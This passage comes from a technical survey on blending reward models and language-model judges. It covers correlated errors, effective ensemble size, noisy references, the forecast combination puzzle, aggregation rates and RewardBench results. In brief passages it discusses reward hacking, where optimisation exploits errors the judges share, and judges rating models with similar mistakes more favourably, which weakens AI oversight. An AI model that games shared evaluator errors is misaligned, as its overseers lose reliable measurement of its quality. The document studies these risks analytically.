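At $\rho = 0.9$, the unconstrained solution puts a weight of 1.29 on component 1 and −0.29 on component 2. Component 2 gets a negative weight, even though it carries information about quality, because the error the two components share is larger in component 2. On average, each unit of error in component 1 comes with $\rho\sigma_2/\sigma_1 = 1.08$ units of error in component 2, so subtracting some of component 2 cancels part of the shared error.

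Blending reduces the variance by only 2.3% in this example, and the gain depends on knowing $\rho$. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the developer uses the weights for 0.9, the variance is 1.07, which is worse than using component 1 alone. At higher correlations, the possible gain is larger, but so is the potential loss from a wrong estimate of $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.99$ the best weights are 3.94 and −2.94, with a variance of 0.45, but if $\rho$ is really 0.95, the same weights give 1.56. Lista notes that once a weight turns negative, the combined uncertainty depends strongly on the correlation, so the correlation must be estimated accurately.

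Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, weighted nine language-model judges by the inverse of their error correlation matrix, a method related to the formula above but for many components, and estimated the weights by cross-validation. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on preference pairs from RewardBench, but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI, a test of choosing the more plausible explanation for a story.

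Requiring non-negative weights is partly a way to discount the estimated correlations. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) describes the constrained solution as equivalent to an unconstrained one computed from reduced covariances. In the example at $\rho = 0.9$, the constraint has the same effect as lowering the covariance from 1.08 to 1.00 and component 2's variance from 1.44 to 1.28.

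A developer should probably set a negative weight to zero unless its sign is the same in every fold and it improves held-out results. The exception is a negative weight justified by something other than the fit, as ArmoRM's correction for verbosity is.

### Near-duplicates and unstable weights

The denominator of the best weight, $D = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, is the variance of $e_1 - e_2$, which measures how much the two components disagree. When the components are near-duplicates, $D$ is close to zero, so small changes in the estimated covariances can change the weight a lot. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that the usual estimates of these covariances can be quite unstable when forecast errors are highly correlated.

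The predictions are much more stable than the weights. For any weight $w$,

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + (w - w^*)^2 D$$

so a wrong weight matters only in proportion to the disagreement $D$. Suppose the developer knows the true quality differences for $n$ examples and fits $w$ by least squares. The standard error of the fitted weight is then about $\sqrt{V(w^*)/(nD)}$. Squaring this and multiplying by $D$ gives the average cost of the error, $V(w^*)/n$, and $D$ has dropped out.

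For two equally good components with $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 200$, the best weight is 0.5. If their errors are independent, the fitted weight is typically within 0.035 of that value. If $\rho = 0.99$, the standard error of the weight is 0.50, so one sample might give weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and the next 0.9 and 0.1. In both cases, the uncertainty in the weight adds only 0.5% to the variance of the blend's error. This added variance grows with the number of components, but the similarity of two components does not by itself increase it.

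A fitted weight is therefore a poor guide to how useful a component is, because a near-zero weight may only mean that a near-copy received the weight instead. Stable predictions also depend on new outputs resembling the validation data. If the two components begin to disagree more and $D$ rises from 0.02 to 0.5, a weight error of 0.5 adds 0.125 to the variance instead of 0.005.

Developers cannot always recognise near-duplicate models by name. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known relationship. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions.

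### Many components and the effective number

For $M$ equally good components with error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, the variance of the plain average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective number of components*, the number of independent components that would give the same variance. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction in the 1960s for survey samples in which neighbours tend to give similar answers. As $M$ grows, $M_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it.

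| Error correlation ρ | 2 components | 5 components | 10 components | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Five components whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind cannot raise this above 1.7. At that correlation, adding one component with different errors helps more than adding ten similar ones.

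Errors shared by all the components limit what blending can gain. Suppose each component's error is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to the pool and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of each other. The average of $M$ components then has error variance $\operatorname{Var}(c) + \operatorname{Var}(u)/M$, so averaging shrinks only the second term. Fitted weights that sum to one also leave the shared error unchanged, because $\sum_j w_j c = c$. A weighted sum can reduce the shared error only if some components carry more of it than others, which is when negative weights are useful.

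If every component is equally good and every pair has equally correlated errors, equal weights are best. Fitted weights can improve on a simple average only when components differ in the size of their errors or in how correlated those errors are.

### Why component scores cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without labels or further assumptions, a developer cannot detect shared error, even by checking whether the components agree. Let $q$ be the true quality of each response to a prompt and $h$ any quantity that averages zero over those responses. Each component's score is the sum of the quality $q$ and its error $e_j$, so replacing $q$ by $q + h$ and every $e_j$ by $e_j - h$ changes no score. The same table of scores is therefore compatible with any amount of shared error.

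Suppose three reward models score one response at 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, and another at 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The first response may really be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and all three models overrate the first by 1 because it is longer. No statistic computed from these six scores can distinguish between the two explanations.

Disagreement among components measures only the independent errors $u_j$, which averaging already reduces. Five components with independent errors of variance 1 have an expected disagreement of 0.8, measured as the variance of their scores around their mean, and their average has an error variance of 0.2. If each component has the same error variance but $\rho = 0.6$, the expected disagreement falls to 0.32, while the error variance of the average rises to 0.68, more than three times as high.

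Labels from outside the pool remove the ambiguity, which gives selection and blending an advantage over equal weights. The labelled examples show how often all components fail together, although no non-negative weights can repair those failures. A search for high scores can also exploit the shared part of the error, and Afrin and Shihab's bound on the resulting overestimate grows with that part.

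### What a noisy reference does to the measurement

True quality is rarely available, so researchers usually measure errors against a reference, such as a stronger judge or a human label. Suppose the reference equals the true quality plus its own error $\eta$, with variance $\tau^2$, and $\eta$ is independent of the components' errors. The measured error of component $j$ is then $e_j - \eta$. The same $\eta$ appears in every component's measured error, so it adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and every covariance. For components with equal variances, the measured correlation is

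$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

The measured correlation is 0.47 when $\sigma^2 = 1$, the true correlation is 0.2 and the reference noise is $\tau^2 = 0.5$. Five components would then appear equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, when they are equivalent to 2.8.

Wrong labels have a similar effect on simple counts of right and wrong answers, because every component that correctly classifies a mislabeled example is counted as wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, two independent components that are each right 80% of the time will have a measured error correlation of about 0.17.

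This noise does not change the best weight, because $\tau^2$ cancels from both the numerator and the denominator of its formula. But the noise does make the benefit of blending look smaller than it is.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two references to estimate the covariance between components' errors. If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the components' errors, the covariance between component $j$'s error measured against the first reference and component $k$'s measured against the second equals the true covariance. In their simulations, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 at every noise level. Real references that meet these conditions are harder to find. When they compared two held-out judges from different model families, the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

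A reference that shares errors with the pool causes the opposite problem, making the pool look more diverse than it is. If the reference overrates long answers as much as the components do, subtracting it removes that shared error from the measurement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to expect shared errors from language-model judges. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51%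 to 41%.

If a judge like this supplies the validation labels, a fit will presumably favour components with the judge's own blind spots.

### Measured correlations between models

In the broadest comparison, Kim and colleagues used 349 language models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face questions, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% on Helm, where it would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

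These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula for the effective number, because $\rho$ depends on how often the models are wrong together. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree.

The third dataset in the same work comes closer. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues correlated the differences between the models' ratings and human ones. In their regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies have a correlation of about 0.65, which would limit a pool of any size to the equivalent of about 1.5 independent models. However, some of that correlation probably comes from noise in the human ratings, which are subjective, because the same human rating is subtracted from every model's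 rating of a given résumé and job.

Goel and colleagues also examined how similarity changes with ability. Their index compares the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Replacing a weak second component with a stronger one raises the threshold $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, so the component can help a blend at higher correlations, but the correlation is likely to rise too.

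Kohli measured the error correlation used in the formula. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 items from each of three natural-language inference datasets, which mostly ask whether one sentence follows from another, and 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. For the inference datasets, the reference was the majority label from 100 human annotators, which should remove much of the noise of a single label. Kohli coded each judge's label as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlated these values between judges.

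| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective number of 9 judges | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Human annotators also disagreed on most of these items, so ambiguity explains some of the overlap, but not all of it, because the effective number of judges was only 2.7 even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much. The highest error correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9.

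The results don't fully support Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome this correlation. Putting all the weight on the best judge is a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it beats the majority vote by 6.5 points. Weighting judges by their accuracy did not produce this gain, but those weights are nearly equal. On MNLI, for example, the judges' accuracies range from 64% to 72%, so the largest weight is only about 11% above the smallest. The comparison with the majority vote somewhat favours the best judge, because Kohli identified it with the same labels used to report its accuracy. A majority vote also discards the sizes of the scores, which a blend of reward models would use.

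A pool with a low effective number can still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a method for labelling e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations had a mean error correlation of 0.36 and an effective number of 2.6, close to Kohli's figures, but the panel beat every individual judge. The difference may lie in how much better the best judge was than the rest. For scores, an effective number of 2.2 means that the average has about 45% of a typical component's error variance, so the average beats the best component only if that component's error variance is above this level. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families, so a new prompt for an existing model added less than a new model did.

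Most of these measurements concern general-purpose language models acting as judges or answering questions, and there is less evidence for trained reward models. Afrin and Shihab found an effective number of about 1.5 for a pool of four, but they measured errors against another learned judge, which could have biased the figure in either direction.

### Modelling the shared error

If scores alone cannot reveal the judges' shared errors, correcting for them without labels requires an assumption about their form. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume that quality is the strongest influence common to all the judges, and that other shared influences, such as a liking for long answers, are weaker or affect fewer judges. They split the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into one part for direct ties between particular judges and another for hidden factors that affect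 many judges. They treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and weight each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. A second version, for yes-or-no judgements and preferences, separates the factors using statistics on three groups of judges at a time.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 judges on 12 datasets. Their headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. Relative to the plain average, error fell by 9%, from 0.686 to 0.623. The second version beat the plain average on all five preference datasets, by 1 to 13 percentage points. The first version did worse than the average on three of the five. On one of those three, its accuracy was 54%, against 63% for the average, possibly because the strongest shared factor in that dataset was not quality.

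Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where their assumption may fail, so that the developer can check which hidden factor represents quality. But a developer with those ratings could also fit the weights to them directly. The experiments compare CARE only with methods that combine scores without labels, so they don't show whether modelling the hidden factors would beat an ordinary blend fitted to the same ratings.

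## How much validation data fitted weights need

Whether a few hundred human ratings are enough to fit weights depends on two sources of loss. The best rule the developer allows may still be poor, or there may be too little data to find it. With selection, the developer chooses among only $M$ rules, so a good one is fairly easy to find, but the best single model may perform much worse than the best blend. Fitting weights makes the best blend available, but the developer needs more data to get close to it.

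For the two components with error standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the number of examples needed depends heavily on the error correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the best blend has an error variance of 0.87, against 1 for the better component alone. Fitting the one free weight on $n$ examples adds about $0.87/n$ to the blend's variance, so the fitted blend beats the better component after about seven examples. At a correlation of 0.8, the best blend reduces the variance by only 0.003, and the fitted blend needs more than 320 examples to beat the better component. Both figures assume that the developer knows the true quality differences and which component is better, but real labels are much noisier.

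### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 20 components each rank 85% of all pairs correctly and make independent errors, and the developer tests them on 1,000 pairs. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} = 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. Some components will be lucky, and selection picks the luckiest. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be about 87.1% accurate, which is 2.1 points too high. On new pairs it will be right 85% of the time.

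| Validation pairs | 10 components | 20 components | 200 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.9 points | 4.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 2.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of components and halves when the number of pairs quadruples. It does not make the choice worse in this example, because all 20 components are equally good. But it biases a comparison between the winner's 87.1% and the score of an equal-weights average chosen in advance, which has no such excess. An average that is truly 86.5% accurate would seem worse than a component that is truly 85% accurate. Scoring both on test data removes the problem, unless the developer keeps reusing the same test pairs.

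Correlated errors make the excess smaller. If the validation pairs happen to be easy, every component's score goes up, which doesn't affect which one wins. When the errors of any two components have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.44 among nine judges on RewardBench, which would reduce the excess from 2.1 points to 1.6. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.7. The shared luck can still raise or lower the winner's score.

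Correlated errors also make it easier to tell which of two components is better, if the developer compares them pair by pair. Suppose A ranks 860 of 1,000 pairs correctly and B ranks 850. Only the pairs on which they differ show which is better. If there are 60 of these, with A right on 35 and B on 25, the standard error of the one-point difference is about $\sqrt{60}/1000$, or 0.8 points. It would be 1.6 points if their errors were independent. If these are also the true rates, A will score higher in about 90% of validation sets of this size, compared with 74% if the errors were independent. Selection is therefore most reliable for similar components, which also gain least from blending.

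### What each fitted weight costs

For blending, the cost of limited data follows from ordinary least squares. Suppose the developer has a reference value $y_i$ for the true quality difference in each pair, and the weights must sum to one. Replacing the last weight with one minus the others gives

$$y_i - d_{iM} = \sum_{j=1}^{M-1} w_j\,(d_{ij} - d_{iM}) + r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the error of the best blend, with variance $V$. This is a regression with $M-1$ free weights. The developer can recombine its $M-1$ regressors into uncorrelated ones with variance 1, which changes the coefficients but not the fitted blend. Each new coefficient then has a sampling variance of about $V/n$. On a new pair, the mistake in that coefficient multiplies a quantity of variance 1, so it adds $V/n$ to the expected squared error. Adding this up over all the coefficients gives

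$$V_{\text{new}} \approx V\left(1 + \frac{M-1}{n}\right)$$

With 10 components, fitting raises the error variance by 18% for $n = 50$ and by 0.9% for $n = 1{,}000$. The approximation slightly understates the increase for small samples. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the exact increase is $(M-1)/(n-M)$, which is 22.5% for 10 components and 50 pairs. On the validation data themselves, the blend's error variance is about 18% below $V$, so fitting appears to reduce the error variance even though it increases it on new outputs.

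*Linear and convex aggregation of density estimators* (Rigollet and Tsybakov, 2018) uses the same step to prove a bound for combining estimates of a probability density. If the density never exceeds $L$, each fitted coefficient adds at most $L/n$ to the squared error, so $M$ coefficients add at most $LM/n$.

Label noise increases the error added by fitting the weights. If the reference has its own independent error with variance $\tau^2$, the regression residual has variance $V + \tau^2$, and each free weight adds $(V+\tau^2)/n$. Before this addition, the blend's error on true quality is still $V$. With $\tau^2 = 2V$, fitting 10 components on 50 pairs therefore increases that error by 54% instead of 18%.

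Preference labels contain even less information, because they record only which response won. When a blend is fitted by logistic regression on $n$ pairs, each fitted weight adds about $1/(2n)$ to the mean log loss on new pairs in large samples, if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. A single component with a fitted scale also has one number to estimate, so blending $M$ components adds about $(M-1)/(2n)$ more loss than scaling one. For 10 components, this is 0.09 with 50 pairs and 0.0045 with 1,000. If the best blend's log loss is 0.01 lower than the best component's, fitting 10 weights improves on that component only with more than 450 pairs. Several pairs that share a prompt may provide less information than the same number of pairs with separate prompts.

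### Why equal weights often win

Economists ran into this problem when combining forecasts. In many studies after Bates and Granger's 1969 work, the plain average did as well as estimated weights or better. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004, after finding it in forecasts of output growth for seven countries.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from small samples. If the best weights are close to equal, a developer who fits them gains almost nothing and still pays for the estimation. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, express this as a condition. Under conditions favourable to least squares, fitted weights beat equal weights only if

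$$V_{\text{equal}} - V > (V + \tau^2)\,\frac{M-1}{n}$$

In their setting, $\tau^2$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have forecast, and it enters the calculation the same way label noise does.

Elliott and Liao compared fitted weights with a plain average on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of predictions for the American economy. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same periods. Fitted weights always did better on the data used to fit them, as they must. On other periods, the plain average did better in about half the groups. Estimating two free weights from 40 observations should add about 5% to the error, and the best possible weights probably often improved on the plain average by less than that. The forecasters' errors were similar in size and highly correlated, as are those of many language-model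 judges.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain why equal weights can beat estimated ones. For two forecasts, estimating the weight raises the whole bowl-shaped curve $V(w)$ by at least $\operatorname{Var}(w)\,D$ in the simple cases they examine, where $D$ is again the variance of the difference between the two. Equal weights are not estimated, so they stay on the lower curve, and their point on it can be below the minimum of the upper curve. They also show that estimated weights can bias the combination even when every forecast is unbiased, if the weights are correlated with the forecasts, often because both come from the same data. Weights fitted to held-out pairs are independent of the scores on new outputs, so a developer who combines finished reward models only has to account for the extra variance.

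*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives a different explanation, arguing that variability in the forecasting models themselves can swamp even large differences due to the weights. That variability matters less here, since a finished reward model gives the same scores whichever validation pairs the developer collects.

In some pools, fitted weights beat equal weights with little validation data. For forecasts with equal error variances, nonnegative correlations and nonnegative best weights, Elliott and Liao found that fitting helps most when the best blend drops some forecasts and averages the rest. Suppose a pool has two reward models with independent errors and eight nearly identical versions of a third, all with error variance 1, and the third model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two. Equal weights give an error variance of 0.82, while averaging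 only the two independent models gives 0.50. Unconstrained least squares beats equal weights after about 24 pairs with exact labels, or about 80 with label noise of $\tau^2 = 2$.

Weighting each component by the inverse of its mean squared error is a compromise. It estimates each component's quality from the data but ignores correlations, which are harder to estimate. Smith and Wallis's simulations support this approach over the full formula. For the components with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, it gives the better one a weight of 0.59. At $\rho = 0.5$, the resulting error variance is 0.88, which closes about three-quarters of the gap between equal weights (0.91) and the best blend (0.87). At $\rho = 0.8$, it is 1.05, which is worse than using the better component alone. The method therefore works poorly when components differ in quality but have highly correlated errors.

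Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, warn against recommending the plain average for everything. They point out that the forecasts in published comparisons have usually passed some screening, and that researchers may say little about the average when it does badly. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can change its performance substantially. In one of their examples, the candidates are the true model and a forecast that ignores the only useful variable. If signal and noise have equal variance, the average's squared error ends up 25% higher than the true model's. (A component that gave every response the same score would not affect a ranking, but one that scored at random would.)

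Their remedy is to include the plain average as a candidate, alongside the individual forecasts and more complex combinations. A developer can do the same with the discrete super learner.

### What aggregation theory guarantees

Statisticians call this general problem *aggregation*. Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp (2007), in *Aggregation for Gaussian Regression*, study $n$ labels $Y_i = f(x_i) + W_i$, where $f$ is the unknown function to predict. The noise terms $W_i$ are independent and normal with the same variance, the components and $f$ are bounded, and the components do not depend on these labels. Performance means squared error. A procedure's guarantee has the form

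$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{squared error}] \le \min_{w \in H} \text{squared error of } w + \Delta_{n,M}$$

where $H$ is the set of weights that the target allows. The *minimax rate* is the smallest $\Delta_{n,M}$ that any procedure can guarantee in the worst case, up to a constant that does not depend on $n$ or $M$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and all constants left out, the rates are:

| Target | Minimax rate | M = 10 | M = 200 |
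|---|---|---|---|
| Best single component | $\log M / n$ | 0.0023 | 0.0053 |
| Best convex blend (non-negative weights summing to at most one) | $M/n$ if $M \le \sqrt{n}$, otherwise $\sqrt{\log(1 + M/\sqrt{n})/n}$ | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Best linear blend (any weights) | $M/n$ | 0.010 | 0.200 |

Baraud, Giraud and Huet (2010), in *Estimator selection in the Gaussian setting*, found the same rates when the noise variance is unknown.

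When $n = 1{,}000$, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 32. With fewer components than that, requiring convex weights does not improve the rate, although it may improve the constant. With 200 components, it makes a large difference. The reason comes from a sampling argument by the mathematician Bernard Maurey. If $m$ components are drawn at random from any convex blend, with its weights as probabilities, replacing the blend with their average adds at most about $1/m$ to the squared error on average, regardless of the pool size $M$. Finding a good set of $m$ components adds about $m \log(M/m)/n$. Ignoring logarithms, the two terms balance when $m$ is near $\sqrt{n}$, which makes the total about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The argument does not work for linear blends, because large positive and negative weights can cancel.

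A slower rate does not imply a worse result, since each rate measures the distance from a different target. Suppose that in a pool of 200 the best component has a squared error of 0.30, the best convex blend 0.25 and the best linear blend 0.20. Setting all the unknown constants to 1 gives these totals:

| Target | Squared error of the target | Total with 1,000 labels | Total with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
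| Best single component | 0.30 | 0.305 | 0.301 |
| Best convex blend | 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.260 |
| Best linear blend | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.220 |

The linear blend is the worst choice with 1,000 labels and the best with 10,000. The developer cannot choose a method from the rates alone, because they do not know the errors in the second column.

Bunea and colleagues show that one procedure can come close to all three guarantees at once. It fits the weights by least squares with a penalty that depends mainly on how many of them are non-zero. It also nearly matches the best blend of any $D$ components, with an error rate of $D\log(1 + M/D)/n$. For three components out of 200 and 1,000 labels, the rate is 0.013, compared with 0.200 for fitting all 200 weights. A large pool is therefore practical if a blend of a few components performs nearly as well as the best blend of all of them. The procedure requires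 searching every subset of components, which is impractical for a pool that size, but the lasso achieves the same rates up to a logarithmic factor. The lasso's guarantee gets worse as components get closer to being duplicates or combinations of one another.

These guarantees for a single procedure multiply the target's error by a factor slightly above 1. Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp (2004) note in *Aggregation for Regression Learning*, an earlier version of the work, that this factor can matter more than the rate. If the best blend has a squared error of 0.25, a factor of 1.1 allows another 0.025 of error, more than the 0.010 that the rate adds for ten components.

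### Why picking the winner can miss the fast rate

The rate $\log M/n$ is for matching the best component, and choosing the component with the best validation score may not achieve it. *Learning by mirror averaging* (Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov, 2008) proves that under squared loss, no procedure that returns a single component can guarantee a rate faster than $\sqrt{\log M/n}$. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.048 for 10 components and 0.073 for 200, again ignoring constants. *Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators* (2014) extends the result to density estimation and shows that choosing the component with the best validation score is as good as any other way of choosing one.

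The proof gives one component an advantage of about $\sqrt{\log M/n}$ over the rest, which is too small to detect reliably among $M$ candidates. Any selection rule will often choose a wrong component and lose the whole advantage. A mixture can hedge. For two components with errors $a$ and $b$ on the same output,

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2+b^2}{2} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

If two components perform about equally well in validation but often disagree, averaging their outputs gives a lower squared error than the mean of their individual squared errors. If they rarely disagree, it hardly matters which one the developer uses.

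Juditsky and colleagues' method starts with equal weights and goes through the validation examples one at a time. After $i$ examples, the weight on component $j$ is

$$\theta_i^{(j)} = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{m=1}^{i} \ell_{mj}\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{m=1}^{i} \ell_{mk}\right)}$$

where $\ell_{mj}$ is component $j$'s loss on example $m$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the weights change more slowly. The final weights are the average of all the weight vectors from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{n-1}$. For losses with enough curvature, the expected loss is at most that of the best component plus $\beta\log M/n$. Squared loss qualifies, and so does log loss when scores are bounded and $\beta$ is large enough. Accuracy does not, because it changes in jumps.

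The slow rate for selection is a worst case, which occurs when the best component's advantage is almost too small to detect. If one component is five percentage points more accurate than all the others, selection on 1,000 pairs will nearly always pick it, so selection performs almost as well as the best component. The slow rate matters when several dissimilar components are nearly tied, which is also when a blend is most likely to help.

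### Fitting components and weights to the same labels

These rates assume that the components were finished before the developer collected the validation labels. Peng (2026), in *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators*, a September 2026 paper, examines what happens when the components and the weights use the same labels. Peng considers components whose predictions on the $n$ examples have the form

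$$\hat f_m = A_m Y + b_m$$

where $Y$ is the vector of labels, and the matrix $A_m$ and vector $b_m$ do not depend on $Y$. Least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty both have this form.

For convex blends, Peng proves that the minimax rate is the same as for finished components. A criterion known as Mallows' $C_p$ achieves it by choosing the weights that minimise

$$\|\hat f_w - Y\|^2 + 2\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(A_w), \qquad A_w = \sum_m w_m A_m$$

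The first term measures how well the blend fits the labels. The second corrects for how strongly each prediction depends on its own label. A component that repeated its labels would fit them perfectly, but the second term would add a penalty of $2\sigma^2$ per example. For linear blends, Peng gets the usual $M/n$ rate only under an extra condition that keeps the label-dependent part of any combination from being concentrated in a few directions.

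The result could save labels when the components are small. A developer who trains several ridge regressions on a language model's frozen features, with numerical ratings as labels, could use every rating for both the components and the weights. However, the theory applies only to squared error on the same inputs, and the criterion requires the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The theory also does not cover a reward model with a fine-tuned network, because its predictions are not an affine function of the labels. For those models, the developer still needs held-out pairs or out-of-fold scores.

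## What comparisons of reward models and judges found

To show whether blending is worthwhile, a study needs to report scores on the same test data for the fitted blend, equal weights, and the component that selection would have picked. Few studies of reward models or judges report all three. Most compare the blend with the component that did best on the test data, which is harder to beat than the selected component because a developer has to choose before seeing those results. Some studies also list models that were too large for the pool. Their scores show what is possible with a bigger budget, but not what selection would have achieved.

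### Fitted weights on RewardBench

Winata and colleagues ran the most complete of these comparisons in 2024. They list 13 reward models but considered only the nine within their size limit of 10.7 billion parameters, the largest of which had 8 billion. They fitted the weights to about 125,000 preference pairs by Bayesian optimisation and tested the weighted combination on RewardBench, whose overall score is the unweighted average of accuracy in four categories.

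| | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 93.5 | 98.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 98.2 |
| Equal weights | 92.5 | 98.3 | 83.1 | 90.8 | 97.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the second-best eligible model | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the best eligible model on this test | 92.9 | 95.5 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, too large for the pool | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

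The blend's lead of 0.6 points over URM is within sampling error. The scored version of RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. (The 8,108 pairs that Winata and colleagues list seem to include an unfiltered version.) If the blend and URM disagree on about 5% of pairs, the standard error of the difference between their overall scores is about 0.5 points. The lead also comes entirely from the chat category, where the blend ranks 12 more of the 358 pairs correctly. URM averages slightly higher across the other three categories, 92.1 to 91.7.

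The one-point lead over equal weights is more likely to be real, though most of it comes from 14 pairs in the hard chat category.

The blend's advantage over selecting one model was probably larger than the comparison with URM suggests. Winata and colleagues also fitted weights to only three models, following their practice of keeping the components that agree best with the tuning labels. These were Skywork's 8B model, GRM-Llama3-8B and internlm2-7b-reward, which scored 92.5, 91.5 and 87.6 on RewardBench. URM was not among them, so a developer who selected one model on the tuning data would have got 92.5 at best, one point below the blend. However, most of the tuning pairs come from Skywork's own collection, and the Skywork model presumably trained on many of them. Without that overlap, selection might have found URM.

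The 125,000 pairs were enough to fit nine weights. By the rule of thumb for logistic regression, fitting them adds only about 0.00003 to the log loss, so estimation error could hardly make a blend of this pool lose. The experiment instead tested whether weights that suit one collection of preference pairs also suit RewardBench, and they mostly did.

Winata and colleagues also trained boosted decision trees, which can combine the scores in nonlinear ways, but these reached 92.9 at best, barely above the 92.8 scored by the blend of three models.

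The full blend gave weight to six models totaling about 35 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a single model above the size limit, scored 93.8. A developer who can run six models one after another but lacks the memory for a 27-billion-parameter model might prefer the blend. Otherwise, the single model is simpler and at least as accurate on this test.

### Weights set by a formula

Many studies that report "weighted" ensembles compute each weight from a property of the component, such as its accuracy, rather than searching for the best weights. Poor results from such a formula are weak evidence against fitting weights.

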